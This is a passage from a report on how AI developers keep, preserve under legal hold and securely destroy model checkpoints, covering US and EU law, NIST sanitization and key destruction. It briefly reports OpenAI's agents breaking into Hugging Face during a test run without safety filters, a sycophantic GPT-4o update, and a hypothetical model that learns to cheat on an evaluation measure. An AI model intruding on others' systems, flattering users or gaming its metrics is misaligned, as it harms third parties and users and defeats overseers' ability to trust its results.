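A letter that OpenAI received in August comes closer to covering weights. Iowa Attorney General (2026) published it on behalf of 15 state attorneys general, including Uthmeier, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material. One is everything "relating in any way to the 'pre-release model'" that took part in the break-in, and they warn of sanctions if OpenAI fails to preserve it. The letter is not a court order and doesn't name weights, but a cautious lawyer would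 include them, because it would be odd to keep every email about a model and delete the model itself.

The letter also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't expect litigation. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence may well have begun earlier, when it learned that its agents had entered another company's systems. Later in August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in the state's own investigation of the break-in.

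### Keeping the exact version after an incident

Investigators who want to know why a model did something need the version that did it. By the time they ask, the company may have trained the behaviour out on purpose, which is good for safety but leaves investigators unable to reproduce it.

Product names don't reliably identify checkpoints, because companies update models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. According to Futurism, several lawsuits over users' welfare focus on GPT-4o, including some that accuse OpenAI of wrongful death. OpenAI announced that it would retire the model by 13 February 2026. Retiring a model from a product doesn't mean deleting its weights, and nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI deleted GPT-4o's. If a court wanted to know how GPT-4o would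 have answered someone on a given day, OpenAI would need the hash of the version it was running that day.

Ramsden and Loring expect courts and regulators to ask what system and version a company used, what information went into it and what controls applied. For a model, that means keeping a good deal besides the weights:

- the weights at the precision at which the model was running;
- the standing instructions that the company gave the model, and any tools it could use;
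- the settings that control how randomly it chooses its words;
- any filters around it, with a note of which ones were switched off.

The last of these would matter in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky cyber activity. Even with everything in place, a rerun may not repeat the original behaviour, since models usually choose words partly at random. Investigators would need to repeat the test many times and count how often the behaviour comes back.

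If investigators also want to know how the model learned the behaviour, they need the rollback saves from around the time it began, which the schedule may be about to delete. Someone must therefore be able to freeze a checkpoint within minutes of an incident, without waiting for a lawyer to define the scope. The lawyers can release it later if it proves irrelevant.

### A hold on day 60 of the 90-day run

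Suppose that on day 60 of the 90-day run from the earlier example, the company's lawyers learn of a likely lawsuit and tell the engineers to delete nothing.

The script stops, and the run writes 48 saves a day for the remaining 30 days, or 1,440 in all. At 14 TB each, they take up 20.2 PB. The alternative is to leave the schedule running for most saves and set aside one weights-only copy a day. At 2 TB each, the 30 copies take up 60 TB.

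| | Blanket hold | One weights-only copy a day |
|---|---|---|
| Files added to the hold by day 90 | 1,440 | 30 |
| Storage | 20.2 PB | 60 TB |
| Cost per month at day 90, at $20 per TB | About $403,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of the following year | About $4.8 million | $14,400 |

In both cases, the company should also freeze the 20 full-state saves that it already held on day 60, which cost $5,600 a month.

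The blanket hold's unknown length is a bigger problem than its cost, which a well-funded developer could pay. The order on OpenAI's logs lasted 136 days, and a run saving at this rate would write about 91 PB in that time.

Whether the daily copies would satisfy a court depends on the dispute. If it concerns how the model behaved in late training, 30 snapshots are probably "substantially as effective" as 1,440, because most neighbouring saves differ little. The snapshots aren't an adequate substitute if the dispute concerns an hour on day 71 when the model began to cheat, so the company should keep the full saves around that hour. If a publisher claims that the run used its articles, the best evidence is the training data and the record of which batches went in, and neither plan preserves those.

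The company shouldn't decide this alone. It could keep everything for a week, which adds 336 saves and 4.7 PB, while its lawyers propose the cheaper plan to the other side or to the judge. At the assumed price, storing them for a month costs about $94,000. Once both sides agree in writing, the company can delete the extra saves.

The register needs a legal hold field that records the case name, scope, date and responsible lawyer. The deletion script should check this field every time it runs. Ramsden and Loring recommend testing in advance whether a company can put AI information on hold without preserving everything. A developer could test this on a small training run.

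### Laws that require documents, not weights

Several AI laws now require developers to keep paperwork for years, but these requirements don't cover the models themselves.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, for the same systems | Automatically generated logs | At least 6 months |
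| EU Code of Practice, for general-purpose models | Documentation of the model, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code of Practice, for serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | At least 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted text of safety documents published with parts removed | 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | The unredacted safety protocol, and details of tests and their results | As long as the model is in use, plus 5 years |

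SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The duty is to guard whatever weights a developer has, so a developer with fewer checkpoints would find it easier to meet.

The 2025 text of the RAISE Act went furthest towards repeatable testing, requiring enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. But outsiders could replicate the procedure on another model, so even this wording didn't require the developer to keep the model it had tested. New York later amended the act to follow California's approach more closely, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

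These rules support the illustrative schedule's approach of destroying an evaluation checkpoint after a year and keeping its test results for much longer.

### Whether the Commission's power to evaluate models implies a duty to keep them

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, comes closer to requiring weights. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies with the Act. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, which the Act says include source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

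This arguably implies a duty to keep models. The power would be of little use if a developer could delete a model the week before the Commission asked for it, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept deletion as an excuse for failing to provide access.

The text better supports the opposite view. The Act's drafters set retention periods for documents and logs and could have set one for weights, but they did not. Under the Code of Practice, secure deletion is one way a developer's duty to protect a model can end, which would make little sense if the law required the developer to keep the model. And a developer can fail to comply with a Commission request only after the Commission has made one, with reasons and a deadline.

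The narrower view of Article 92 seems better, though no court has ruled on it. A developer already keeps the weights of a model on the market because it needs them to serve customers. It should stop deleting checkpoints once the Commission asks for access or is plainly about to. It is less clear whether a developer must keep a model it withdrew some months ago, since the Commission might still want to examine a risk the model created while in use. Keeping an evaluation checkpoint for a year after the model is retired would cover most such requests. Nothing in Article 92 suggests that a developer must keep the thousands of intermediate checkpoints from a training run.

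### Orders to destroy models built on unlawful data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has several times made companies destroy models as well as the data used to develop them. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, and required it to confirm under oath that it had done so.

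The FTC imposed similar terms in 2022 on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. In 2023, it did the same to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images and anything they had built from them.

All of these companies used fairly small, specialised models, and they settled without challenging in court the FTC's power to order models destroyed. Nobody knows whether the agency would order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or whether a judge would uphold the order.

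For a frontier developer, the words "in whole or in part" would make the order very broad. If the unlawful data entered the 90-day run on day 40, the order would cover every later checkpoint and any model fine-tuned from one, because all of them would derive partly from that data. Checkpoints from before day 40 would be unaffected, but the developer would have deleted most of them under the schedule. By the end of the run, the rollback saves would go back only to about day 76. The best starting point would be the weekly weights-only copy from day 35, and the developer would have to repeat the last 55 days of training.

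It could keep even that copy only if it could prove when the data went in. It could do so with the register's step and parent fields and a record of which batches the run used. Without them, the safest way to comply would be to destroy everything.

### Copyright and the contents of weights

US copyright law allows a court, in its final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them, such as moulds, master recordings and film negatives. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. A judge could refuse that request or order some other "reasonable disposition".

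Book authors settled a similar case with Anthropic for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement so far, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy any models.

An order to destroy weights is easier to justify if the weights contain the protected works. Two European courts reached different conclusions on whether they do, within a week of each other in November 2025. In Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image-generating model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the pictures it learned from.

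A regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters count as a reproduction even though they are stored only as numbers.

Different evidence partly explains why the two rulings differ. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular texts, while the London judge considered a model that, on the evidence, stored no copies. Both were first-instance decisions open to appeal. If the Munich approach prevails, whether a checkpoint infringes will depend on what it has memorised, which a developer can test. An early checkpoint may have memorised much less than the final model from the same run, so an order against the final model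 would not necessarily cover the early checkpoint.

### Personal data and conflicting orders

European data-protection authorities have been arguing over whether a large language model stores personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority took the position that it doesn't, because the model holds only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. Under that view, nobody can demand that a developer erase personal data from the weights, although people can still make demands about the training data and the model's answers.

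The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, was more cautious in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a developer claiming anonymity has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, an authority may order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model itself.

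A developer could be ordered to destroy a model that a lawsuit elsewhere requires it to keep. European data-protection law makes an exception to the right to erasure for data needed in legal claims, and Anthropic's promise to destroy the pirated books was subject to any legal duty to preserve them. But an order may not contain such an exception, so the developer should ask for one before the deadline. It should offer to delete every copy except one, which it would keep offline and which only its lawyers could authorise anyone to access. The developer should destroy that copy as soon as the lawsuit ends, and the register entry has to include this instruction. Otherwise the script would return the checkpoint to its former class, whose retention period might still have months to run.

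## Destroying expired checkpoints and proving it

When a checkpoint's retention period ends, deleting one file is rarely enough, because the checkpoint may have several copies, including some in backups that nobody can alter. ISO divides destruction into three steps: checking that the rules allow it, carrying it out, and documenting it. For checkpoints, these steps need splitting further. The following sequence is an illustration, and no standard prescribes it.

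1. List expired entries. A script reads the checkpoint register every day and picks out entries whose expiry date or event has passed.
2. Check for holds and dependent models. The script drops any checkpoint under a legal hold, and any that another model still needs, such as the base of an adapter in use.
3. Obtain approval, at a level that matches the checkpoint's value.
4. Delete every copy in the register.
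5. Destroy the encryption keys, if the copies were encrypted and the keys protect nothing else.
6. Search for copies that the register missed.
7. File a destruction record.

Approval can take days, so the script should repeat the second step immediately before the fourth. If the search runs after the deletion, anything it finds is a copy that the deletion missed.

### Who approves a deletion

ISO ties the level of approval to the nature of the records and the risks of disposing of them. A policy may authorise the disposal of short-lived records in advance, so that whoever created them can carry it out. Core operational records need more detailed documentation and the approval of someone who can make sure that they are no longer needed for operational, legal or audit purposes.

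Automatic rollback saves belong at the low end. In the 90-day run from the earlier example, the schedule deletes 4,300 of the 4,320 saves during training, or about 48 a day. A manager asked to approve each deletion would end up approving them without examining the files. It is better for management to approve the rule once, as part of the schedule, and let the training program apply it. The program should be able to delete only files in the rollback class.

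Final weights belong at the other end, since replacing them could mean repeating the whole run. The approver has to know about products, lawsuits and audits, and at most companies no single person does. A named executive could approve the deletion after the model's owner and a lawyer have each signed. The levels in between might look like this:

| What has expired | Who approves | What they confirm |
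|---|---|---|
| Automatic rollback saves during a run | Management, once, through the schedule | The rule is sound |
| The last rollback saves after a run closes | The run's owner | The next training stage has started cleanly |
| Research and evaluation checkpoints | The owner and one person from another team | The results are on file and no question is open |
| A surplus copy of any checkpoint | The storage manager | A remaining copy loads and its hash matches |
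| The last copy of final weights or an archival checkpoint | A named executive, after the owner and a lawyer | No product, investigation or public promise depends on it |

### What NIST accepts as sanitization

The usual US reference on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote the current edition, which NIST published on 26 September 2025 to replace one from 2014. It is voluntary for private companies. Like their July 2025 draft, it describes three methods:

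| Method | Typical technique | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the data with ordinary write commands | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface |
| Purge | Dedicated erase commands, or cryptographic erasure | Laboratory recovery; the device usually remains usable |
| Destroy | Melting, burning or disintegrating the device | Laboratory recovery; the device is gone |

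Deleting a file generally falls short of all three, because the system marks the space as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it.

Overwriting can also miss data, especially on flash drives. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. The drive may have stored user data anywhere in the full 1,024 GB, so overwriting everything the user can reach could miss up to 124 GB. The 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only 35 GB. What survived would probably be scattered fragments, but few companies would want to rely on that. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco, that the final edition recommends purging instead of clearing where possible.

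The guidance is mostly written for disposing of whole drives, but an expired checkpoint usually shares its drives with files the company wants to keep. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing a whole device, because sensitive data may have spilled outside the area being erased. They accept partial erasure in some circumstances and note that it is easier when different portions of the data are encrypted with different keys. They write that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option on rented cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drives.

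Developers should give each checkpoint its own keys from the moment the training program saves it. If one key protects 200 checkpoints, a developer can't destroy just one of them by deleting the key.

### Destroying the keys

Cryptographic erasure makes a checkpoint unreadable by destroying a key needed to decrypt it. The storage system encrypts the checkpoint with a data key, and often encrypts that key with a second one, called a wrapping key. Destroying either key is enough, provided no other copy of it survives and no unwrapped copy of the data key exists anywhere. NIST recommends destroying keys by zeroization, which means overwriting them, for example with zeros or random data.

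Destroying the encryption key typically takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard, whereas overwriting a 14 TB full-state checkpoint at 1 GB per second would take almost four hours. It also makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including copies in a backup that nobody can alter.

A large checkpoint may have more than one data key. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2025 standard for the encryption used in most self-encrypting drives recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB of data (about 1.1 TB) and forbids using it for more than 256 TiB. Under the recommendation, a 14 TB checkpoint would need 13 keys. A company that wanted to erase the checkpoint in one operation could encrypt all 13 with a single wrapping key and later destroy only that key.

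Key destruction fails if a usable copy of the key survives. Companies back up their keys because losing one means losing the data, and some also place a copy in escrow with a third party. The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erasure for backed-up or escrowed keys unless the organisation is highly confident about where the keys are and how they have been managed. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, reports a similar warning in the final edition. A developer that manages its keys centrally, outside the drives, therefore has to know where every key backup is before it can count a checkpoint as erased. NIST says the final edition clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable.

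Cryptographic erasure also fails if someone holds an unencrypted copy. The draft rules the method out when encryption was switched on after sensitive data had already reached the device, or when nobody knows whether that happened. Checkpoints pose a further difficulty because servers normally decrypt the weights to run the model. A server's memory empties when the power goes off, but a plaintext copy cached on its local disk remains, so engineers have to find and erase such copies separately.

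A cloud provider may also control the key. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense describes cloud services that automatically encrypt data with keys the provider creates and manages. The customer then has to rely on the provider to destroy the key. Customers can instead keep control of the keys by running their own key system outside the cloud and encrypting everything before uploading it.

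Even perfect deletion of the key leaves the encrypted data behind. Connolly reports that the final edition urges caution with data that stays sensitive for a long time, because future computers, including quantum computers, might break the encryption. This seems a minor worry for most checkpoints, since open models will probably have surpassed them long before then. A checkpoint with a rare dangerous capability warrants both destroying the key and deleting the encrypted files.

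### Checking the result and recording it

NIST distinguishes verification, which checks whether the erasing operation finished successfully, from validation, which checks whether the data is actually gone. An engineer can verify that a flash drive was overwritten without errors, but shouldn't validate the result if the method could have missed the drive's spare capacity. NIST's draft calls for reading back samples of an erased device only if the organisation requires it. Checking the tool's completion status and looking for errors is normally enough.

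However, a completion message is weaker evidence than it looks. The draft tells buyers to ask manufacturers what a drive reports if it finds a defect where it stored the key. In the draft's sample answer, the drive tries to rewrite the faulty location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked.

NIST recommends completing a certificate for each device after sanitization. The fields include the manufacturer, serial number, method, technique, tool and version, along with the name and signature of whoever checked the result. The final edition also adds validation to the certificate, according to Connolly. These fields suit a drive leaving the building, but a checkpoint may be spread in pieces across hundreds of drives that stay in use. A record for a checkpoint could borrow the fields about method and responsibility, and describe copies instead of devices:

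| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Run, step and hash, with the hashes of any resharded or compressed versions |
| Sample | A few thousand of the weights, for recognising stray copies later |
| Authority | Class, expiry date and the version of the schedule in force |
| Checks | When the script looked for holds and dependent models, and what it found |
| Approval | Names, positions and dates |
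| Copies | For each one: location, method, tool and version, time and result |
| Keys | An identifier for each destroyed key, and where its backups were |
| Search | Systems covered, method, date and anything found |
| Outstanding | Any copy that still exists, why, and when the company can delete it |
| Sign-off | Who verified the results, who validated them, and when the record closed |

Automatic rollback saves don't need a full record for each deletion. The deletion script can log one line per save, with the run, step, hash, time and result, and the run's owner can file one full record when the run closes. At 1 KB a line, a log of 4,300 deletions takes up 4.3 MB.

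The draft doesn't say how long to keep certificates. New Jersey tells its agencies to keep records of disposition actions permanently, even for low-rated AI systems. Developers have little reason to keep theirs for less time, because the records are tiny and questions about a deletion can arise years later, as OpenAI found with its book datasets. Keeping a record doesn't preserve the checkpoint, since nobody can rebuild a model from a hash or from a few thousand weights out of a trillion. But the record lists storage locations and key identifiers that would help an intruder, so the company should restrict who can read it.

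### What a destruction record can prove

Copies of a deleted file can remain in places the person deleting it never sees. Backup software may have copied it the night before. Storage systems that keep old versions of files often record a deletion as a new version and leave the earlier one recoverable. A cloud provider may hold replicas in several data centres and remove them on its own schedule.

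ISO's definition of destruction, "beyond any possible reconstruction", is very hard to prove. A company can use the register entry, the logs and the key records to show that it deleted the copies it knew about, but to show that no other copy exists, it would have to know every place a copy could be, including a thief's computer. NIST's wording is easier to meet because it refers to a level of effort, but it too applies only to the storage that somebody sanitizes. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that when an organisation loses track of its media, certificates show that particular devices were sanitized but not that all of them were.

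Specialists haven't settled what counts as proof that a single device has been sanitized. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues, who include both of the NIST guide's authors, listed "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" among the open questions, and guidance on sanitizing cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

A destroyed checkpoint can sometimes be recreated from an earlier one. If engineers still have the save from step 1,000, along with its optimizer state, random-number state and the matching training data, they could repeat the training to step 2,000 and get something very close to the save they destroyed. Taken literally, ISO's definition might require the company to destroy the earlier save and the data as well. It seems more sensible to read "reconstruction" as recovering the file from what is left of it. But if a company destroys a checkpoint because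 the model is dangerous, it should also address the means of recreating it.

A search can make it less likely that a copy remains, but it can't prove that none does. Searching for the original hash finds only exact duplicates, so the scan should also compare the numbers inside very large files with the sample of weights in the destruction record. The comparison should allow for rounding in case someone has compressed the weights. The scan would still miss a copy encrypted with a key the company doesn't hold.

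A developer can measure how well its search works by hiding decoys, files of random numbers in the same formats as real checkpoints, with a sample on record for each. Suppose the search finds 18 of 20 decoys, so it detects about 90% of what is there. If *u* is the chance, before searching, that one unregistered copy exists, and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that it still exists after a search that finds nothing is

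$$\frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d) + (1-u)}$$

With *u* at 20%, which is only a guess, and *d* at 90%, the result is 2.4%. Twenty decoys give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, and the calculation is valid only if any stray copy would be on one of the systems searched. A company can therefore defend the claim that it searched these 14 systems with a method that finds about nine copies in ten, but not the claim that no copies remain.

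### Deletion by mistake or on purpose

An effective destruction procedure can also destroy the wrong checkpoints. A script may misread an expiry date, or an engineer may record that a run has finished when it has only paused. A departing employee or an intruder might delete checkpoints deliberately, for revenge or to demand money. ISO's security principle covers accidental loss of content as well as accidental release, so secure destruction includes protecting against these cases.

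One remedy is to wait between approval and final deletion. For 14 days, for example, the company could withdraw everyone's access and disable the keys without destroying them, which leaves the checkpoint recoverable but useless to almost anyone. It would also notify the owner and everyone who has loaded the checkpoint in the past year. Keeping a 14 TB checkpoint for two more weeks costs about $130 at the price assumed earlier. If the yearly risk of theft is 2%, one copy has less than a 0.1% chance of being stolen in that time, even if disabling the keys gives no protection.

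The delay is less practical for automatic rollback saves, because even a week's worth would take up several petabytes. For these, the company can instead limit how many saves the script deletes each day. If a run writes 48 saves a day, the script could stop and alert an engineer before deleting more than 60 in a day. A faulty script or an intruder using the script's account could then do only limited damage before someone noticed.

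The other remedy is two-person approval, in which two people must authorise a deletion from separate accounts. The storage system has to enforce this, because an angry administrator can ignore a rule in a handbook. It works best when the two people know different things, since teammates may share a mistaken belief that a run is over. Two-person approval is also starting to appear in hardware. Chandramouli and colleagues point to a Trusted Computing Group specification for multiparty authorization of a drive's encryption keys, which uses external keys to control access and sanitization.

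Both safeguards have to cover keys as well as files. Someone who can destroy a wrapping key can make every copy that depends on it unreadable in a fraction of a second, even if the files are in locked storage. The person who starts a deletion should also not be able to shorten the delay.

In an emergency, such as an intruder moving through the network, two weeks is too long to wait. The company can disable the keys at once, which stops anyone from decrypting the stored files while it decides whether to destroy them.

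### One checkpoint with five copies

Consider an evaluation checkpoint of a 1-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 TB as 16-bit weights. The company retired the model a year ago, so the checkpoint expires today, on day 0. The register lists five copies:

| Copy | Location | Protection | How the company destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation store | Wrapping key A | Delete the files and destroy key A |
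| 2 | Second data centre | Wrapping key A | Delete the files and destroy key A |
| 3 | Rented cloud storage | Encrypted before upload, under wrapping key B | Delete the files and destroy key B |
| 4 | Test server (4-bit version, 0.5 TB) | None | Purge the server's drive |
| 5 | Backup system | The backup system's own key, which also protects other files | Wait for the lock to end, then delete |

The backup software runs every night. For each file still in place, it renews a lock that prevents anyone, including administrators, from deleting the backup copy for 35 days. The lock is meant to prevent malicious deletion, but it also delays legitimate deletion.

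On day 0, the script lists the checkpoint and finds no holds or dependent models. The owner and a colleague from another team approve the deletion on day 2. Engineers disable keys A and B, disconnect the test server, and remove the checkpoint from the nightly backup. The backup last renewed its lock on the night of day 1, so copy 5 stays locked until day 36.

Nobody objects during the 14-day delay. On day 16, the script checks for holds again and finds none. Engineers delete copies 1 to 3, destroy both keys and their backups, and purge the test server's drive. They then search for a sixth copy and find none. The destruction record now shows four copies destroyed and one outstanding until day 36, so the record has to stay open.

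Several things could still go wrong in those 20 days. If a disk failure forced the company to restore the evaluation store from its backup on day 25, the checkpoint would come back with everything else. The restore procedure therefore has to include checking the destruction records and deleting the checkpoint again. If lawyers issued a hold on day 20, only copy 5 would be left to preserve, and someone would have to extend its lock before the lock expired.

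On day 36, the script checks for holds a third time and the backup system deletes copy 5. An engineer tries to restore it, fails, and attaches the result to the record. The two approvers close the record on day 37. If the engineers had left the nightly backup running until day 16, the last lock would have run until day 50, keeping the record open for two more weeks.

The company could have finished sooner if the backup had stored copy 1 encrypted under key A. Destroying that key on day 16 would have made the backup unreadable too, and the company could have closed the record after the search, noting that an unreadable file would remain until day 36. But the backup would have given less protection against sabotage, because anyone able to destroy key A could have made the backup useless as well.

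## Why few AI companies appear to run formal schedules

A destruction procedure depends on a company having a retention schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any frontier developer has one, because most of what companies publish about model weights covers who can access them, and little covers how long they are stored.

### What companies have published

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines the policies' provisions on model weights as measures to stop unauthorised access. A developer could take every such measure and still keep all the checkpoints it has saved.

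METR's comparison of twelve developers is a weak guide to any single company. A list of common elements would omit a deletion rule that only one developer had, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has such a rule. The comparison doesn't cover Mistral, and it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced five times.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed the security controls it planned for more capable models. The list, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), includes neither an inventory of weight copies nor a rule for deleting them. It does include an automated inventory of all the software the company uses, and fake model weights to help expose intruders. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval.

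Anthropic activated a set of these protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff machines and authorisation by two people. The current version of the company's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and misconduct by insiders. If those logs record each time a job saves or copies a checkpoint, they would contain much of the information a checkpoint register needs.

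For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which requires a company to approve each new full copy of its weights. It says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models is the clearest public statement about how long a developer keeps weights. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript and its own analysis with the weights. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes. ISO would call this a transfer, and it would give the promise the final action it lacks.

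Companies rarely publish their internal records rules, so Anthropic or any other developer could be deleting expired checkpoints on a formal schedule without having disclosed it.

### Rotation settings in training software

The closest thing to a retention schedule in common use is a training software setting, often called rotation, that limits how many checkpoints a job keeps. Defaults vary by tool. Orbax, a library for saving checkpoints from programs written in Google's JAX framework, keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit, according to its source code. Keras' *OrbaxCheckpoint* and Kauldron are both built on Orbax, but by default the first keeps one checkpoint and the second keeps three.

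PyTorch Lightning, a training library, keeps one checkpoint by default (Lightning AI, *Source code for lightning.pytorch.callbacks.model_checkpoint*). Hugging Face's Trainer keeps all checkpoints unless the user sets a limit (Hugging Face, *Trainer features*).

Applied to the 90-day run from the earlier example, which writes 4,320 saves of 14 TB each, the default limits would leave very different amounts in storage:

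| Software | Checkpoints kept by default | Storage at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Orbax | All | 60.5 PB |
| Hugging Face Trainer | All | 60.5 PB |
| Kauldron | 3 | 42 TB |
| Keras with Orbax | 1 | 14 TB |
| Lightning AI's PyTorch Lightning | 1 | 14 TB |

A frontier developer would probably change these defaults and may not use any of these libraries. ByteDance, for example, wrote its own checkpoint system.

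Orbax's older options could partly implement the rollback rule in the illustrative schedule. One option sets how many saves to keep, and another exempts saves at a chosen time interval from deletion. Setting them to six and one day would keep the latest six saves and one from each day, but the daily saves would never expire. By day 90, the run would have about 90 daily saves (1.26 PB), compared with 14 (196 TB) under the illustrative schedule.

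Orbax's current *CheckpointManager* reference steers users towards a single "preservation policy" that decides which checkpoints to keep. A job can also attach its own notes to each save. A developer could record a checkpoint's class and owner in those notes and write a policy that uses them, so some of the tools for a schedule already exist.

By default, though, these settings don't record a checkpoint's purpose, its owner or a legal hold, and they produce no destruction record. They only limit the number of files kept or rank them by score. One Hugging Face Trainer option, for example, keeps only the checkpoint with the best result on a chosen measure. If the model has learned to cheat on that measure, the job will keep the cheating version and delete the last honest one, which investigators would most want for comparison.

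Rotation also acts only on the copies that the job manages:

- Orbax warns against using its manager in evaluation jobs that share a directory with the training job, so any copies those jobs make are outside its control.
- On a local disk, Lightning AI's software won't delete files outside its own directory. If a resumed run saves to a new directory, the software forgets all but the best of the earlier checkpoints, and nothing deletes the others.
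- On remote storage, Lightning's safeguards work the other way. Locally, it never deletes the checkpoint that a run resumed from, but this protection doesn't apply to cloud storage, so a resumed run could remove a checkpoint that another team still needed.
- When a cluster is about to stop a job, the Hugging Face Trainer can make an emergency save. If the save is cut short, an incomplete checkpoint stays behind with a marker file that the Trainer doesn't check for.

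A "deleted" checkpoint may still exist. On Google's cloud storage, Orbax can move old checkpoints to another folder in the same bucket for someone to delete later. This is faster than deleting them immediately, but anyone with access to the whole bucket can still copy them. Orbax can also delete old files in the background, and if the program exits too early, some of those deletions may never finish.

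### What checkpointing research measures

Researchers have done a good deal of work on checkpoints, but mostly to save time and disk space. In the *LLMTailor* experiments described earlier, for example, saving checkpoints took 20.6% of the total time in one fine-tuning job on a 7-billion-parameter model, and saving half the layers each time cut this to 12.8%.

The same team went further in a later paper. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, save each layer of a model only when it has changed enough to be worth saving. At every step *t*, the software measures how much layer *ℓ* has moved relative to the size of its weights:

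$$u_\ell(t) = \frac{\text{mean}\,|W_\ell(t) - W_\ell(t-1)|}{\text{mean}\,|W_\ell(t-1)|}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to keep the arithmetic stable.) The method adds up these changes until the total passes a threshold, normally 0.001, then saves the layer with its optimizer values and resets the total to zero. In their tests, this saved most layers about every 200 steps, which implies an average change of about five parts per million per step. The method also saves any layer whose last copy is 1,000 steps old, even if the layer has hardly changed.

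After a crash, the software assembles a checkpoint from the newest copy of each layer. The paper reports up to 22.6 times less checkpoint data and up to 1.31 times faster training than existing systems. After a restart, the training loss differed by at most 0.54% from that of an uninterrupted run. The tests used open models in the later stages of training, so the results might differ for frontier pre-training.

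These savings would complicate a retention schedule. A model restored at step 5,000 might combine one layer saved at step 4,850 with another saved at step 4,100. A rule that keeps only the latest six saves could delete the only recent copy of a layer that changes slowly, so the deletion script would have to keep the newest file for every layer. The register would need to list each checkpoint as a set of files from different steps.

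### Cheap storage as an explanation

The apparent lack of schedules has several possible explanations, and each implies something an outsider could look for. One is that storage is too cheap to worry about, in which case developers would delete checkpoints only when disks filled up or bills grew large.

The INTELLECT-2 team limited its relay servers to five versions because the disks would otherwise have filled up. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, but it calls keeping their weights a "low-cost first step".

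The worked example suggests why companies might stop at rotation. Once rotation has cut the bill for the 90-day run to about $6,100 a month, nobody in finance is likely to ask about the remaining checkpoints, even though they include the final weights. The savings are a good reason to rotate, but once they are made, there is almost no financial reason to do the further work of a schedule.

Cost can't explain why security teams haven't asked for deletion, since they care more about theft than about the storage bill. Part of the reason may be that deleting some of the checkpoints in a single store hardly changes the chance of a break-in, and RAND's detailed advice doesn't include deletion either. A company could reasonably have considered deletion and given it low priority.

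### The research case for keeping checkpoints

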